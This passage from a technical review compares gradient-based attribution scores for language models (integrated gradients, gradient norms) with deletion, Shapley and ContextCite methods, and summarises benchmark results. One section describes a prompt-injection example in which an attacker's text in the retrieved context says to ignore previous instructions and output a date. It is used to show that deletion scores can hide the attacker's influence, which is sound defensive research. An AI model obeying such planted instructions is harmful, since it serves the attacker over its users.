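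Picard and colleagues construct an image that produces activations close to zero just before the classifier's last layer. This image removed information more effectively than the standard fillers and stayed closer to the training data. It has to be made separately for each model, which suggests that no single replacement text would be neutral for every language model.

### When a complete score cannot predict a change

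A user might hope to read more from an IG score than the effect of one particular replacement. A positive score for a passage could suggest, for instance, that strengthening its wording would make the response more probable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing, under these conditions:

- The scores satisfy completeness. They must also satisfy a property called linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG has both properties.
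- The question concerns how the output behaves while a feature stays within some range around its real value, and the reference value lies outside that range. If the reference is a distribution of values, at least some of it must lie outside.
- The model could be any member of a family rich enough to combine the behavior in question inside the range with piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

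Suppose two models each take a single feature whose real value is 1 and whose reference value is 0. As the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1, one model's output rises and the other's falls, but both output 1 at the real value and 0 at the reference. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 in both models, so the score can't tell a user whether the output rises or falls over that range. If two models instead agree throughout the range and differ only at the reference, they get different scores.

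The theorem covers any rule a user might apply to the scores to decide which of two behaviors a model has. The rule's worst-case probability of being right when the model has the first behavior, plus its worst-case probability of being right when the model has the second, cannot exceed 1, the same total that tossing a coin achieves.

The theorem's conditions exclude some important cases, such as linear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its scores do reveal its behavior near the real input. The theorem also doesn't contradict the exact result for a single passage, because that result concerns the effect of replacing the passage with the reference. With a mask reference, the IG score for passage A can equal the effect of masking A and still be useless for predicting the effect of changing "Thursday" to "Friday" in A.

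Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous features and extend it to groups of features, which could be all the embedding coordinates of a passage. Predicting leave-one-out effects from ordinary IG is a different problem, because the missing passage takes its reference value while the others keep their real ones. This prediction can also fail. In the two-passage examples given earlier, IG gave the same scores whether the response needed both passages or only one of them, but the deletion effects differed.

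Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, because a worst-case theorem does not show that trained networks behave this badly. For each dataset they trained ten networks and used the attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. IG was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. However, the experiments changed features by at most 10% of their range, so they are weak evidence about removing a whole passage.

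Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the change of interest and running the model on it. This can take many evaluations when the change is open-ended. They estimate that reliably checking whether a model responds to any small change in ten features takes about 20,000. Measuring the effect of removing one particular passage takes a single extra forward pass.

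## Whether deletion is the right standard

A gradient score that fails to match the deletion effect is only at fault if the deletion effect is worth predicting. The case for treating deletion as the truth rests on two premises:

1. A passage contributed to a response to the extent that removing it makes the response less probable.
2. The model's behavior on the shortened prompt shows how it used the passage in the full prompt.

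Cohen-Wang and colleagues rely on the first premise when they argue that removing a part of the context should substantially affect the response if that part led to it. Their evaluation relies on it too, since one of their measures removes the highest-scoring passages and records the fall in log-probability. When it removes only one passage, leave-one-out gets the best possible score by definition, so the measure can't reveal a fault in deletion. The second premise usually goes unstated, but the argument depends on it because the model wrote its response to the full prompt, not the shortened one.

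### Two texts with the same date

*TracLLM* gives an example that casts doubt on the first premise. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in the context gives its streaming launch date as April 22, 2025. Another is an attacker's instruction to ignore previous instructions and output that date.

In an invented example, the model gives the date a probability of 0.97 with both texts, 0.95 with either one and 0.10 with neither. As with the two meeting reminders, deleting either text alone lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, compared with 2.27 for deleting both. An investigator who looked only at the individual scores would conclude that the attacker's text had little effect. Each score is still a correct measure of what happens when one text is deleted and the other remains, since the response would have survived that deletion.

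*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one region of a document tests whether that region was necessary. Removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. The third question is which copy the model read, and neither test answers it.

In one study of long documents with charts and tables, researchers gave four models six-page prompts and masked either the annotated location of a fact or every copy they had found. The models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the annotated location was masked, but 20% to 53% when every known copy was masked. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers chose prompts that contained a copy. But copies are common: about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark had one outside the annotated location, and a human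 review suggested that the true share was closer to a third. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same query are also likely to overlap.

Removing passages in groups is an obvious fix, but the right groups are hard to find because a prompt with 100 passages has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the region being tested, search for other regions that might state it, and check each candidate. Masking the copies found this way closed 78% of the accuracy gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. Masking every block of text that contained the same key number or phrase lowered accuracy further, but it covered three times the area, much of it unrelated.

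Deleting a passage from the prompt cannot remove a copy of its information that the model learned in training. Trinh and colleagues therefore distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. They compared a model's passage rankings before and after finetuning it on some of the relevant documents. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods they tested, where 1 means identical. They count this instability as unfaithfulness. That is fair if the score should describe the knowledge, but a finetuned model may depend less on the text in its prompt, and in that case a deletion score should fall.

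### Two texts that are both needed

*TracLLM* gives an example of the reverse case, in which the model needs both of two texts about Alice, Bob and Charlie to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. The paper uses the example to criticize a different method, which scores each text by the probability of the response when that text is the entire context. Under that method, both texts could score low.

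When a conclusion depends on two texts together, deleting them one at a time counts their joint effect twice. If the conclusion has a probability of 0.9 with both texts and 0.5 otherwise, deleting either text lowers the log-probability by 0.59, and so does deleting both. Each text gets credit for the full joint effect, so the two scores sum to 1.18.

This objection is weaker than redundancy because removing either text does make that much difference, as with the lamp in the study-room example. The double counting matters only when the scores are used to divide something, such as a payment between the publishers of the two texts.

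### Averaging over other prompts

Another reply is to measure a passage's effect in many contexts instead of only the full one. ContextCite removes each passage with probability one half and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from the set of passages that remained, and uses each passage's weight in the model as its score.

The Shapley value averages more systematically. Let v(K) be the response's log-probability when the context contains only the passages in the set K, and let N be the set of all n passages. The Shapley value of passage i is

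$$\phi_i = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding passage i to the passages in K. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the passages in K come before i. The deletion effect is the term in which K contains every other passage. It has a weight of 1/n, the same as the effect of adding the passage to an empty context. Each text has a Shapley value of 1.14 in the *Andor* example and 0.29 in the example about height, half of the joint effect in each case.

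*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The scores add up to the total, passages that contribute equally to every set get equal scores, a passage that never changes anything gets 0, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) write in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that these properties generally fail for retrieved documents because the log-probability is not additive across documents. This is a mistake, because the Shapley value has all four properties however strongly the documents interact. The fourth property only means, for example, that a document's score for a two-token response is the sum of its scores for the two tokens.

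The real drawback is that averaging hides the reason for a score. Suppose five passages matter to a response, and the output is 1 when the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise:

| Score for each passage | Any one of the five is enough | All five are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting it from the full context | 0 | 1 |
| Adding it to an empty context | 1 | 0 |
| Linear fit to random subsets | 1/16 | 1/16 |
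| Shapley value | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Neither average distinguishes five copies of a fact from five steps of an argument. The first two rows together do, and they need only about 2n runs of the model. Trinh and colleagues similarly test whether the model still answers correctly without the top-ranked passages and whether it answers correctly with only those passages. If the passages are sufficient but not necessary, the rest of the context can supply the same information.

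Ablating random subsets can also be unreliable when the context contains many copies of a fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula may fail in this case, because the response changes only when every copy is removed. With five copies, one random subset in 32 omits them all on average, and 32 is the smallest number of subsets they used. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split the credit among copies. The annotated location of a copied fact received about a third of the score given to facts without copies, although all the copies together received about as much as a single location normally would.

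*TracLLM* addresses this dilution by averaging only the largest of a passage's effects, such as the top 20%. Over all possible orders, this would give every passage in both columns of the table a score of 1. The scores no longer add up to the total, but an investigator doesn't need them to.

Some researchers want duplicate passages to score low. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* counts this as an advantage because it rewards authors for writing something new. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) goes further and gives a passage credit only for what the rest of the context could not supply, which is close to what leave-one-out does. The low scores that deletion gives redundant passages are therefore a problem for someone tracing an attack, but not for someone deciding which documents to drop from a prompt.

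Exact Shapley values also need a run for every subset of passages, which means 1,024 runs for ten documents and more than a billion for 30 sentences. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this by changing the value function v. It rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer and computes exact Shapley values from those ratings. These values divide credit for supporting the answer, which isn't the same as credit for causing it.

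### Text with a hole in it

The second premise is doubtful when removing a passage changes the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. If the response was that Charlie visits San Francisco, the measured effect of deleting the second sentence includes the effect of changing the third sentence's meaning.

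Numbered lists have a similar problem. Suppose step 5 of a procedure is "repeat step 3", and someone deletes step 2. If software renumbers the list, the old step 5 refers to the wrong step. If it doesn't, the list jumps from 1 to 3, and the model can detect that something is missing.

A more general objection is that the shortened prompt may be "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The usual version of this objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because the model lost information or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal reject this version in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They argue that for a given trained model there is no ambiguity, because removing the words caused the change.

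People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about the words in question. But on a kind of input that never occurred in training, the output depends largely on chance factors, such as the random numbers used to initialize the model. For example, if a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which the classifier has never seen. The measured importance of every word then depends on an arbitrary output for that token.

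Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Cutting the tokens out of the text lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than hiding them from the model's attention. Training new BERT classifiers on the normal examples plus copies with most of the tokens removed raised accuracy on ablated inputs by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the apparent importance of words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about documents, they used a random search to find the tokens whose removal most lowered the model's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 56 points with ordinary training and 32 points with the new training.

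The size of an ablation effect can therefore depend heavily on whether the model was trained on inputs with gaps. But after retraining, as after finetuning a chat model on masked inputs, the scores no longer explain the original model.

The objection is weaker for whole passages. Removing half of the tokens at random leaves fragments, whereas removing one document out of ten leaves nine ordinary documents, which should be no more unusual an input for a chat model than ten. Yuan and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that masking random lines with the same total area as the copies changed only about 4% to 10% of the correct answers, far fewer than masking the copies themselves. The objection is stronger for single sentences, and stronger still for random subsets and Shapley values, which on average leave out about half of the other passages. These last two methods handle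 redundancy by relying more heavily on the second premise.

Several checks are easy to run. One can delete an irrelevant passage of the same length and see how much the log-probability changes. One can also score two dependent sentences as a single passage, or replace "he" with "Charlie" before starting. A third check is to compare the score from removing a passage with the score from replacing it with a placeholder, an alternative that Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention. A placeholder such as "[item removed]" would keep a list's numbering intact. Similar scores are reassuring but not conclusive, because removal and replacement can do some of the same damage. For example, replacing Charlie's sentence with a placeholder could still leave "he" referring to John.

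Plain gradients avoid these problems because they are computed only on the real prompt. For the same reason, they can't establish what the model would output without the passage.

### Scoring the old wording

Even a clean deletion doesn't show what the model would write instead. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of "The meeting is on Thursday" from 0.8 to 0.2, the lost probability may have gone to "It's on Thursday" or to "The meeting is on Friday". The deletion effect is 1.39 in both cases.

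The fixed text can also hide an influence, for example when a model's written reasoning already states the answer. In a shorter example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context gives only a year of birth, and a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Someone who scores only the second sentence may find that no passage mattered.

The alternative is to let the model write a new response after each deletion and measure how similar it is to the old one. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared several such similarity measures with the log-probability of the original output. The log-probability ranked parts of the input noticeably differently from the other measures. It also held up best when each ranking was tested against measures other than its own, so they recommend it where it is available. But when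 they showed explanations of news summaries to 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more of them thought a ranking based on regenerated text explained the summary better than one based on log-probability. This shows which explanations people find convincing rather than what the model did. Regenerating also takes more computation, and the result depends on the choice of similarity measure.

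A third option is to change a passage instead of deleting it. As described earlier, Abbas and colleagues replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. For 220 of the claims they tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the model could produce the original value without any passages, so deleting them would probably not have changed the answer. Yet after the edit, the model gave the false value in 191 of those cases, so the passages could determine the answer even though the model didn't need them.

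Leave-one-out scores were poor at distinguishing claims that followed the passages and claims that came from memory. Given a random claim of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly 54% to 67% of the time across six models, where guessing would give 50%. Abbas and colleagues explain that deletion removes support for every possible value at once, whereas an edit forces the model to choose between two.

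### Wrong predictions and wrong questions

When the two methods score a passage differently, the gradient may have mispredicted the effect of deleting it, as it did for reminder A once B was gone. A better approximation, or running the deletion itself, would fix that error.

With both reminders in the prompt, the gradient and deletion can agree perfectly that A is worth 0.054, and a user who wants to know where the model learned the day will still be dissatisfied. No improvement to the gradient would help, because the user needs a different test:

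| What the user wants to know | Test |
|---|---|
| Would this response still be likely without the passage? | Delete the passage and score the response |
| Does the response depend on this fact? | Delete every passage that states it |
| Is the passage enough by itself? | Delete everything else |
| What would the model write without it? | Delete it and generate a new response |
| Does the model follow the passage or its memory? | Change the fact and generate a new response |
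| How should several sources share the credit? | Compute Shapley values |

Only the first of these is the deletion effect that the gradient approximates. A gradient score can also be a bad estimate of that effect and still be useful. In the *Andor* example, a gradient norm might be large for both texts, which would make it a poor estimate of the deletion effect but helpful to someone searching for the attacker's instruction. Evaluations therefore need to test separately how well a score predicts the effect of deletion and how well it finds a responsible passage.

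## How well gradient scores match deletion effects in experiments

If gradient scores matched deletion effects perfectly, deleting a passage with a score of 0.69 would halve the response's probability. Most experiments test only whether gradient scores rank passages in roughly the same order as deletion effects do. Gradient norms can at best match this order, because they are not in units of log-probability.

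### Three measures of agreement

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a measure called the top-k log-probability drop. It takes the k passages that a method scores highest, deletes them all together, and records how far the response's log-probability falls. If Tₖ is the set of those passages, then

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus T_k)$$

A larger drop means the method found more influential passages. By definition, no method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out at k = 1, but another method can at higher values of k. Suppose the meeting prompt had a fourth passage with a deletion effect of 0.04. Leave-one-out would then rank A first and the new passage second, although deleting A and B together lowers the log-probability by 1.558.

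Their other measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which uses random subsets of the passages. For each subset, they add up the scores of the passages that remain in the prompt and treat the total as a prediction. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the response's actual probabilities. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

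The five versions of the meeting prompt whose probabilities appeared earlier can serve as the subsets. Suppose the gradient norms of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1.

| Prompt contains | Probability of "Thursday." | Sum of deletion effects | Sum of gradient norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.086 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 0.95 | 0.076 | 6 |
| A and C | 0.92 | 0.044 | 4 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.022 | 3 |
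| C only | 0.20 | −0.010 | 1 |

The deletion effects rank all five prompts correctly, for an LDS of 1, even though they predict a drop of 0.086 when both reminders are removed and the actual drop is 1.558. The gradient norms score 0.9 because they swap the first two prompts. A norm can't be negative, so it can't show that C slightly lowers the probability.

Liu and colleagues treat leave-one-out as the ground truth and check whether a faster method finds the passages with unusually large deletion effects. They identify unusual effects with a statistical test that measures how many standard deviations the largest effect lies above the mean and compares that number with a critical value. If the effect is an outlier, they remove it and repeat the test on the next largest.

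They then rank all the passages by the faster method's scores and compute the average precision. For each outlier, they calculate the fraction of passages ranked at or above it that are outliers, then average those fractions. If the two outliers in a prompt rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mean over all examples is the mean average precision (mAP). With one outlier among 41 passages, a random ranking would average about 0.10.

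An outlier only has to stand out from the other passages in the same prompt. A deletion effect of 0.04 counts as an outlier if the other 40 effects are close to 0, even though it's far below the 0.69 cutoff that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for relevance. Passages that make the response much less likely don't count, because only high values can qualify.

### Gradient norms and deletion

ContextCite gets its scores from ablations, so a benchmark that compares it with gradients compares them with a method that already uses deletion results. ContextCite fits a linear formula to those ablations with LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly 0. This lets it work with fewer ablations than passages, provided that only a few passages matter. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences received most of the weight,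 and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

The linear formula usually fits well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted its predictions against the actual log-odds for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, using 256 ablations per example. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 on news summaries, 0.77 to 0.99 on TyDi QA, and 0.37 to 0.96 on Natural Questions.

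The main benchmark used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of TyDi QA, HotpotQA and a set of news articles to summarize. The researchers scored every context sentence separately for each sentence of the response. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, the L1 gradient norm, the average attention a context sentence receives, and the similarity between the embeddings of the context sentence and the response sentence. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all of them on both measures, although at k = 1 it could at best match leave-one-out.

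An appendix adds a third model, Mistral-7B, two more question-answering datasets, and two more gradient scores. The L2 norm was slightly less effective than the L1 norm, and gradient times input was less effective than the norm. The second result is the opposite of what we would expect from the fading argument, since only the signed sum of gradient times input estimates a fall in log-probability. The paper doesn't explain it. The gradient results appear only in charts without printed values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

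The top-1 drop is a fairer test than LDS of how well gradients estimate leave-one-out effects, though it only checks the top-ranked passage. LDS uses random subsets that leave out about half of the passages on average, while a gradient describes the model's behavior very close to the full prompt. A low LDS could therefore mean that the gradient estimates single deletions badly, or that the effects of single deletions poorly predict the effect of removing half the context. ContextCite has an advantage on LDS because it fits its formula to subsets of the same kind.

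Liu and colleagues tested gradients against leave-one-out more directly, and on much larger models. Their main target was Llama 3.1 70B, and they repeated the experiments with Qwen 2.5 72B. They computed exact deletion effects for about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Questions about | Passage | Passages per example | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia article | Sentence | 50.1 | 1,592 |
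| HotpotQA | Several Wikipedia articles | Sentence | 41.2 | 1,249 |
| QASPER | A research paper on language processing | Paragraph | 38.2 | 4,116 |

Their gradient score for each passage was the Frobenius norm of the gradient with respect to the passage's token embeddings. They describe it as the gradient of the response's likelihood, whereas most of the other scores discussed here use the log-likelihood. For a whole response, both give the same ranking, because the gradient of the likelihood p is p times the gradient of log p, and p is the same for every passage.

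In the AttriBoT paper's experiments, the gradient norm was never more precise for the same amount of compute than AttriBoT, a set of shortcuts for computing deletion effects. Some of those shortcuts took less time than computing embedding similarities. Only one comparison method, the sum of attention weights, beat AttriBoT at any level of compute, and only with Qwen, where attention's mAP was about 10 points higher than with Llama. Attention's performance also varied by model for Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found it close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini.

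These results are a good reason to prefer approximate deletion to a gradient norm for predicting the effects of deletion. The norm may still be useful, since a method can find many of the outliers and still do worse than one that finds more. The paper again charts the gradient's precision without printing the values.

The derivations about interactions suggest that gradient scores match deletion effects less well as passages grow. QASPER's paragraphs average 108 tokens and HotpotQA's sentences about 30, but comparing results on the two datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of passage size, because they also differ in their questions, documents and prompt lengths.

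### Integrated gradients and replacement

Neither benchmark included integrated gradients (IG). *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* compares IG with ablation at the sentence level, but its ablation replaces each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens instead of deleting it. The experiments tested two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models on three tasks. In MorehopQA, the model reasons through several documents. In Facts, it reads nine statements from Wikipedia and lists three of them. In Math, it solves word problems padded with irrelevant sentences.

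The researchers ran a deletion test on each ranking, replacing sentences from the highest score down and tracking the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the curve is better. The table gives the average area for IG first and for sentence replacement second, over 500 examples per cell:

| Task | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA | 0.274 / 0.281 | 0.474 / 0.341 | 0.297 / 0.218 | 0.395 / 0.305 |
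| Facts | 0.287 / 0.244 | 0.299 / 0.245 | 0.244 / 0.177 | 0.210 / 0.207 |
| Math | 0.257 / 0.289 | 0.429 / 0.285 | 0.310 / 0.238 | 0.204 / 0.195 |

Replacement did better in 10 of the 12 cases, and both exceptions involved the smallest Llama model. A second version of the test, which also accounts for the size of the scores, gave the same winner in every case. Some of the differences are too small to matter, such as 0.210 against 0.207.

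The test favors replacement because it uses the same intervention that produced the replacement scores. IG had other disadvantages. The researchers averaged its token scores over each sentence, which dilutes the score of a long sentence with one decisive phrase and loses completeness. They also used only 20 points on the path, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient. IG fades all the sentences together, so it splits credit between sentences that interact. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. For three of the four models, IG agreed better than replacement with the sentences known to matter in the math problems, so the choice of standard can reverse the result.

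The paper's own method, CAGE, combines scores differently for responses that include reasoning. It first scores the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated sentence, sets negative scores to 0, and rescales the scores for each generated sentence so they add up to 1. It then passes credit back through the generated text. Suppose a final sentence gets 0.4 of its credit from prompt sentence X and 0.6 from an earlier generated sentence, which itself got 0.3 from X and 0.7 from prompt sentence Y. X then receives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and Y, which would receive nothing without this step, receives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

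If A is the matrix of rescaled scores, the total influence along all such routes is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

CAGE, which better accounts for the model's reasoning, improved both IG and replacement scores, reducing the area under the curve in all 12 cases. With CAGE, ablation by replacement still had a smaller area than IG in 11 cases and tied with it in the other.

### A cleaner test inside the network

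Two difficulties with using IG on text are finding a reference input and combining the scores of many tokens. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested IG in a setting that has neither problem. Their prompts described ethical dilemmas, with or without a sentence suggesting that the writer was in the wrong. Holding the response fixed, they trained a small module to add a vector, called an edit, to the model's internal state at every token, about halfway through the network. The edits make the model's predictions with one version of the prompt more like its predictions with the other.

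They used integrated gradients (IG) to divide the improvement among the edits, with 16 points on a path from no edits to the full edits. To measure each edit's actual effect, they then removed that edit, kept all the others, and reran the rest of the network. "No edit" is a natural reference input because it is the model's ordinary computation, so nobody has to choose a filler.

In each text they checked ten edits: the five with the largest IG scores, ignoring sign, and five chosen at random. The table gives the median Spearman correlation between each score and the measured effects:

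| Score for an edit | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

IG clearly adds information beyond the size of an edit. RelP multiplies each edit by a single modified gradient, which, among other changes, treats the divisors in normalization layers as constants. Its correlations may be low partly because of where that gradient is computed. Im and colleagues computed it with no edits in place, where it estimates the effect of adding a first edit. Their ablations removed one edit and kept all the others, so the gradient with all edits in place would have been a more natural estimate.

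The way Im and colleagues chose the ten edits makes high correlations easier to get. If the five selected edits all had positive scores and larger effects than the five random ones, the Spearman correlation would average 0.76 even if IG ordered the edits within each group no better than chance. When they instead included every token in ten responses, the correlations were lower. They suspect this is because most tokens have scores near 0, where noise largely determines the order.

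Each edit affects one token's internal state, so these correlations provide little direct evidence about passages of text. IG could match deletion effects less well for passages because the reference input is unnatural and the tokens in a passage interact. But a whole passage can have a much larger effect than one edit, which would make its rank less sensitive to noise. Even in the favorable setting tested here, IG only moderately predicted the effect of removing one thing at a time.

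### When single deletions are not the standard

Removing one step from a long chain of reasoning often has no measurable effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested sets of steps, looking for a small set that still led the model to the right answer on math problems it could not reliably solve without reasoning.

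To compute their gradient score for one step's influence on a later step, they sum the later step's token probabilities, take the gradient of that sum with respect to the earlier step's embeddings, and compute the gradient's Frobenius norm. Because the score uses gradients of probabilities, it gives little weight to tokens that the model was nearly certain to write.

The search works as follows:

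1. Start from the end of the reasoning and keep the steps with the most influence, directly or through other steps.
2. Rank the remaining steps by their average influence on later ones.
3. Try removing each step, lowest rank first.
4. Make a removal permanent only if the model still answers correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened reasoning remains reasonably probable.

Because of the final checks, even a bad ranking ends with a working set of steps, but a better ranking can make that set smaller. Nikankin and colleagues compared the gradient version with one that removed steps in random order and one that asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which steps mattered. Across five models and two datasets, the gradient version kept a smaller share of the steps than random order in nine of ten cases, by 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-20B on HARP, a set of competition problems, it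 kept 23.0% of the steps, while random order kept 26.2%. In the tenth case, Olmo 3 on HARP, the gradient version kept 2.2 points more than random order.

Random order kept fewer steps than Gemini's ranking in all ten cases, so it is a demanding comparison. But most of the reduction in steps came from the repeated testing. The random version also skipped the first step of the search, so the ranking alone doesn't explain the difference between its results and the gradient version's. The experiment is evidence that gradient norms contain some information about which steps can be removed, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the effect of removing any one step.

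Another way to depart from plain deletion is to average over what might have stood in the missing text's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for single tokens. If P is the prompt, v is a possible replacement for its j-th token, and P₍ⱼ→ᵥ₎ is the prompt with that replacement, the score is

$$A_j = \log p(R \mid P) - \log \sum_v p(v \mid \text{rest of } P)\; p(R \mid P_{j \to v})$$

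The model itself supplies the probability of each replacement. Because it normally predicts only the next token, the calculation uses Bayes' rule to account for the later part of the prompt.

This avoids both gaps and meaningless filler, but it makes the redundancy problem worse. Suppose that after reading passage A, the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.9 as the missing word in passage B. If the response has a probability of 0.95 with "Thursday" in that position and 0.90 with any other word, the weighted average is 0.945 and the score is only 0.005. Shilpika and colleagues similarly found, using seven short prompts and eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, that tokens with scores near 0 were mostly easy to guess from the rest of the prompt, except in the older models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

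Negative scores mark wording that made the response less likely than the model's own alternatives would have. In one prompt, the second half of "Passage" had a negative score on Llama-3.2-1B, which preferred the ending of "Sentence". After the researchers changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

There is a simple gradient estimate of this score. If x̄ⱼ is the average embedding of the possible replacements, weighted by their probabilities, then a first-order expansion gives

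$$A_j \approx g_j \cdot (x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

This score is gradient times input, with the model's average guess as the reference instead of zero. It estimates the effect of changing one word. Extending the exact score to passages would be much harder, because the number of possible replacements is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the passage's length.

### Why the norm can beat the signed sum

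Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the gradient norm worked better than gradient times input for sentences, as Bastings and colleagues had found for planted tokens on BERT. The model's confidence can't explain this difference, because although the gradient vectors shrink when the model is nearly certain of its response, both scores use the same vectors.

The best-supported explanation is that normalization layers cancel out changes in an embedding's length, which pushes gradient times input toward 0 but not the gradient norm. In a Llama model, gradient times input then mostly reflects the part of the gradient that bypasses the first normalization layer through the residual connection, while the norm also includes the part that passes through the layer.

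Holding the divisor in those layers constant helped in Ali and colleagues' tests and had mixed results in Edin and colleagues' tests, but neither group compared the modified score with a gradient norm on passages. Good evidence supports this account of why gradient times input is weak, but it's less certain that the account explains the ranking in ContextCite's benchmark.

Three other explanations are conjectures:

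- **Canceling signs.** If many tokens have noisy scores, their signed sum can put an irrelevant passage near the top or wipe out the score of a relevant one. Adding up the absolute values of the tokens' products would show whether the signs are to blame, but the benchmark's gradient scores do not include that sum.
- **Length.** A norm gives longer passages higher scores, and deleting a longer sentence may well remove more information. The slight advantage of the L1 norm over the L2 norm fits this idea, since the L1 norm grows faster with length. Ranking sentences by length alone would be an easy check, but neither Cohen-Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues list it among their comparison methods.
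- **Few strong negative effects.** A model writes its response after reading the full prompt, so the passages with the largest effects probably tend to support what it wrote. Ignoring the sign would then cost little. It would cost more for a response that someone else wrote, or for one that the model chose despite strong evidence against it.

In the experiment with internal edits, the size of an edit predicted its effect better than RelP did. This is a loose parallel, because the size of an edit is not a gradient norm. It shows only that an unsigned measure can predict effects better than a signed first-order estimate.

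### Comparisons missing from these studies

None of the three studies that scored sentences or paragraphs of a prompt compared all three main gradient scores:

| Study | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | IG | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Deleting the top passages or random subsets |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Deleting each passage |
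| *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* | No | No | Yes, averaged over tokens | Replacing sentences |

The largest omission from these experiments is a comparison of summed integrated gradients (IG) scores with the effects of real deletions. It should use several reference inputs, because the choice of reference can change both the scores and their total, and it should report agreement with single deletions separately from agreement with deletions of random subsets. IG moves all the passages from the reference input to the real input together and shares credit for their interactions. It may therefore predict the removal of half the context better than the removal of one passage, which average scores over sentences can't test.

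These studies also leave open how accurately gradient times input estimates the size of a deletion effect. Plotting predicted against measured drops in log-probability would show whether the estimates are consistently too small, as saturation would cause for confident answers. Repeating the comparison with token-by-token log-odds would show how much of the error comes from the output. Scoring the same prompts by sentence, by paragraph and by document would test whether the error grows as each passage contains more interactions.

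Evidence is also lacking for very long prompts, where a gradient would save the most computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only examples that fit in Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window, and Liu and colleagues' longest dataset averaged about 4,100 tokens.

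## How well each method finds passages known to be responsible

Most experiments that compare gradients with ablation also use ablation to score the methods, which favors methods that delete or replace passages. To test whether a method finds the passage behind a response, researchers need a way other than ablation to know which passage was responsible.

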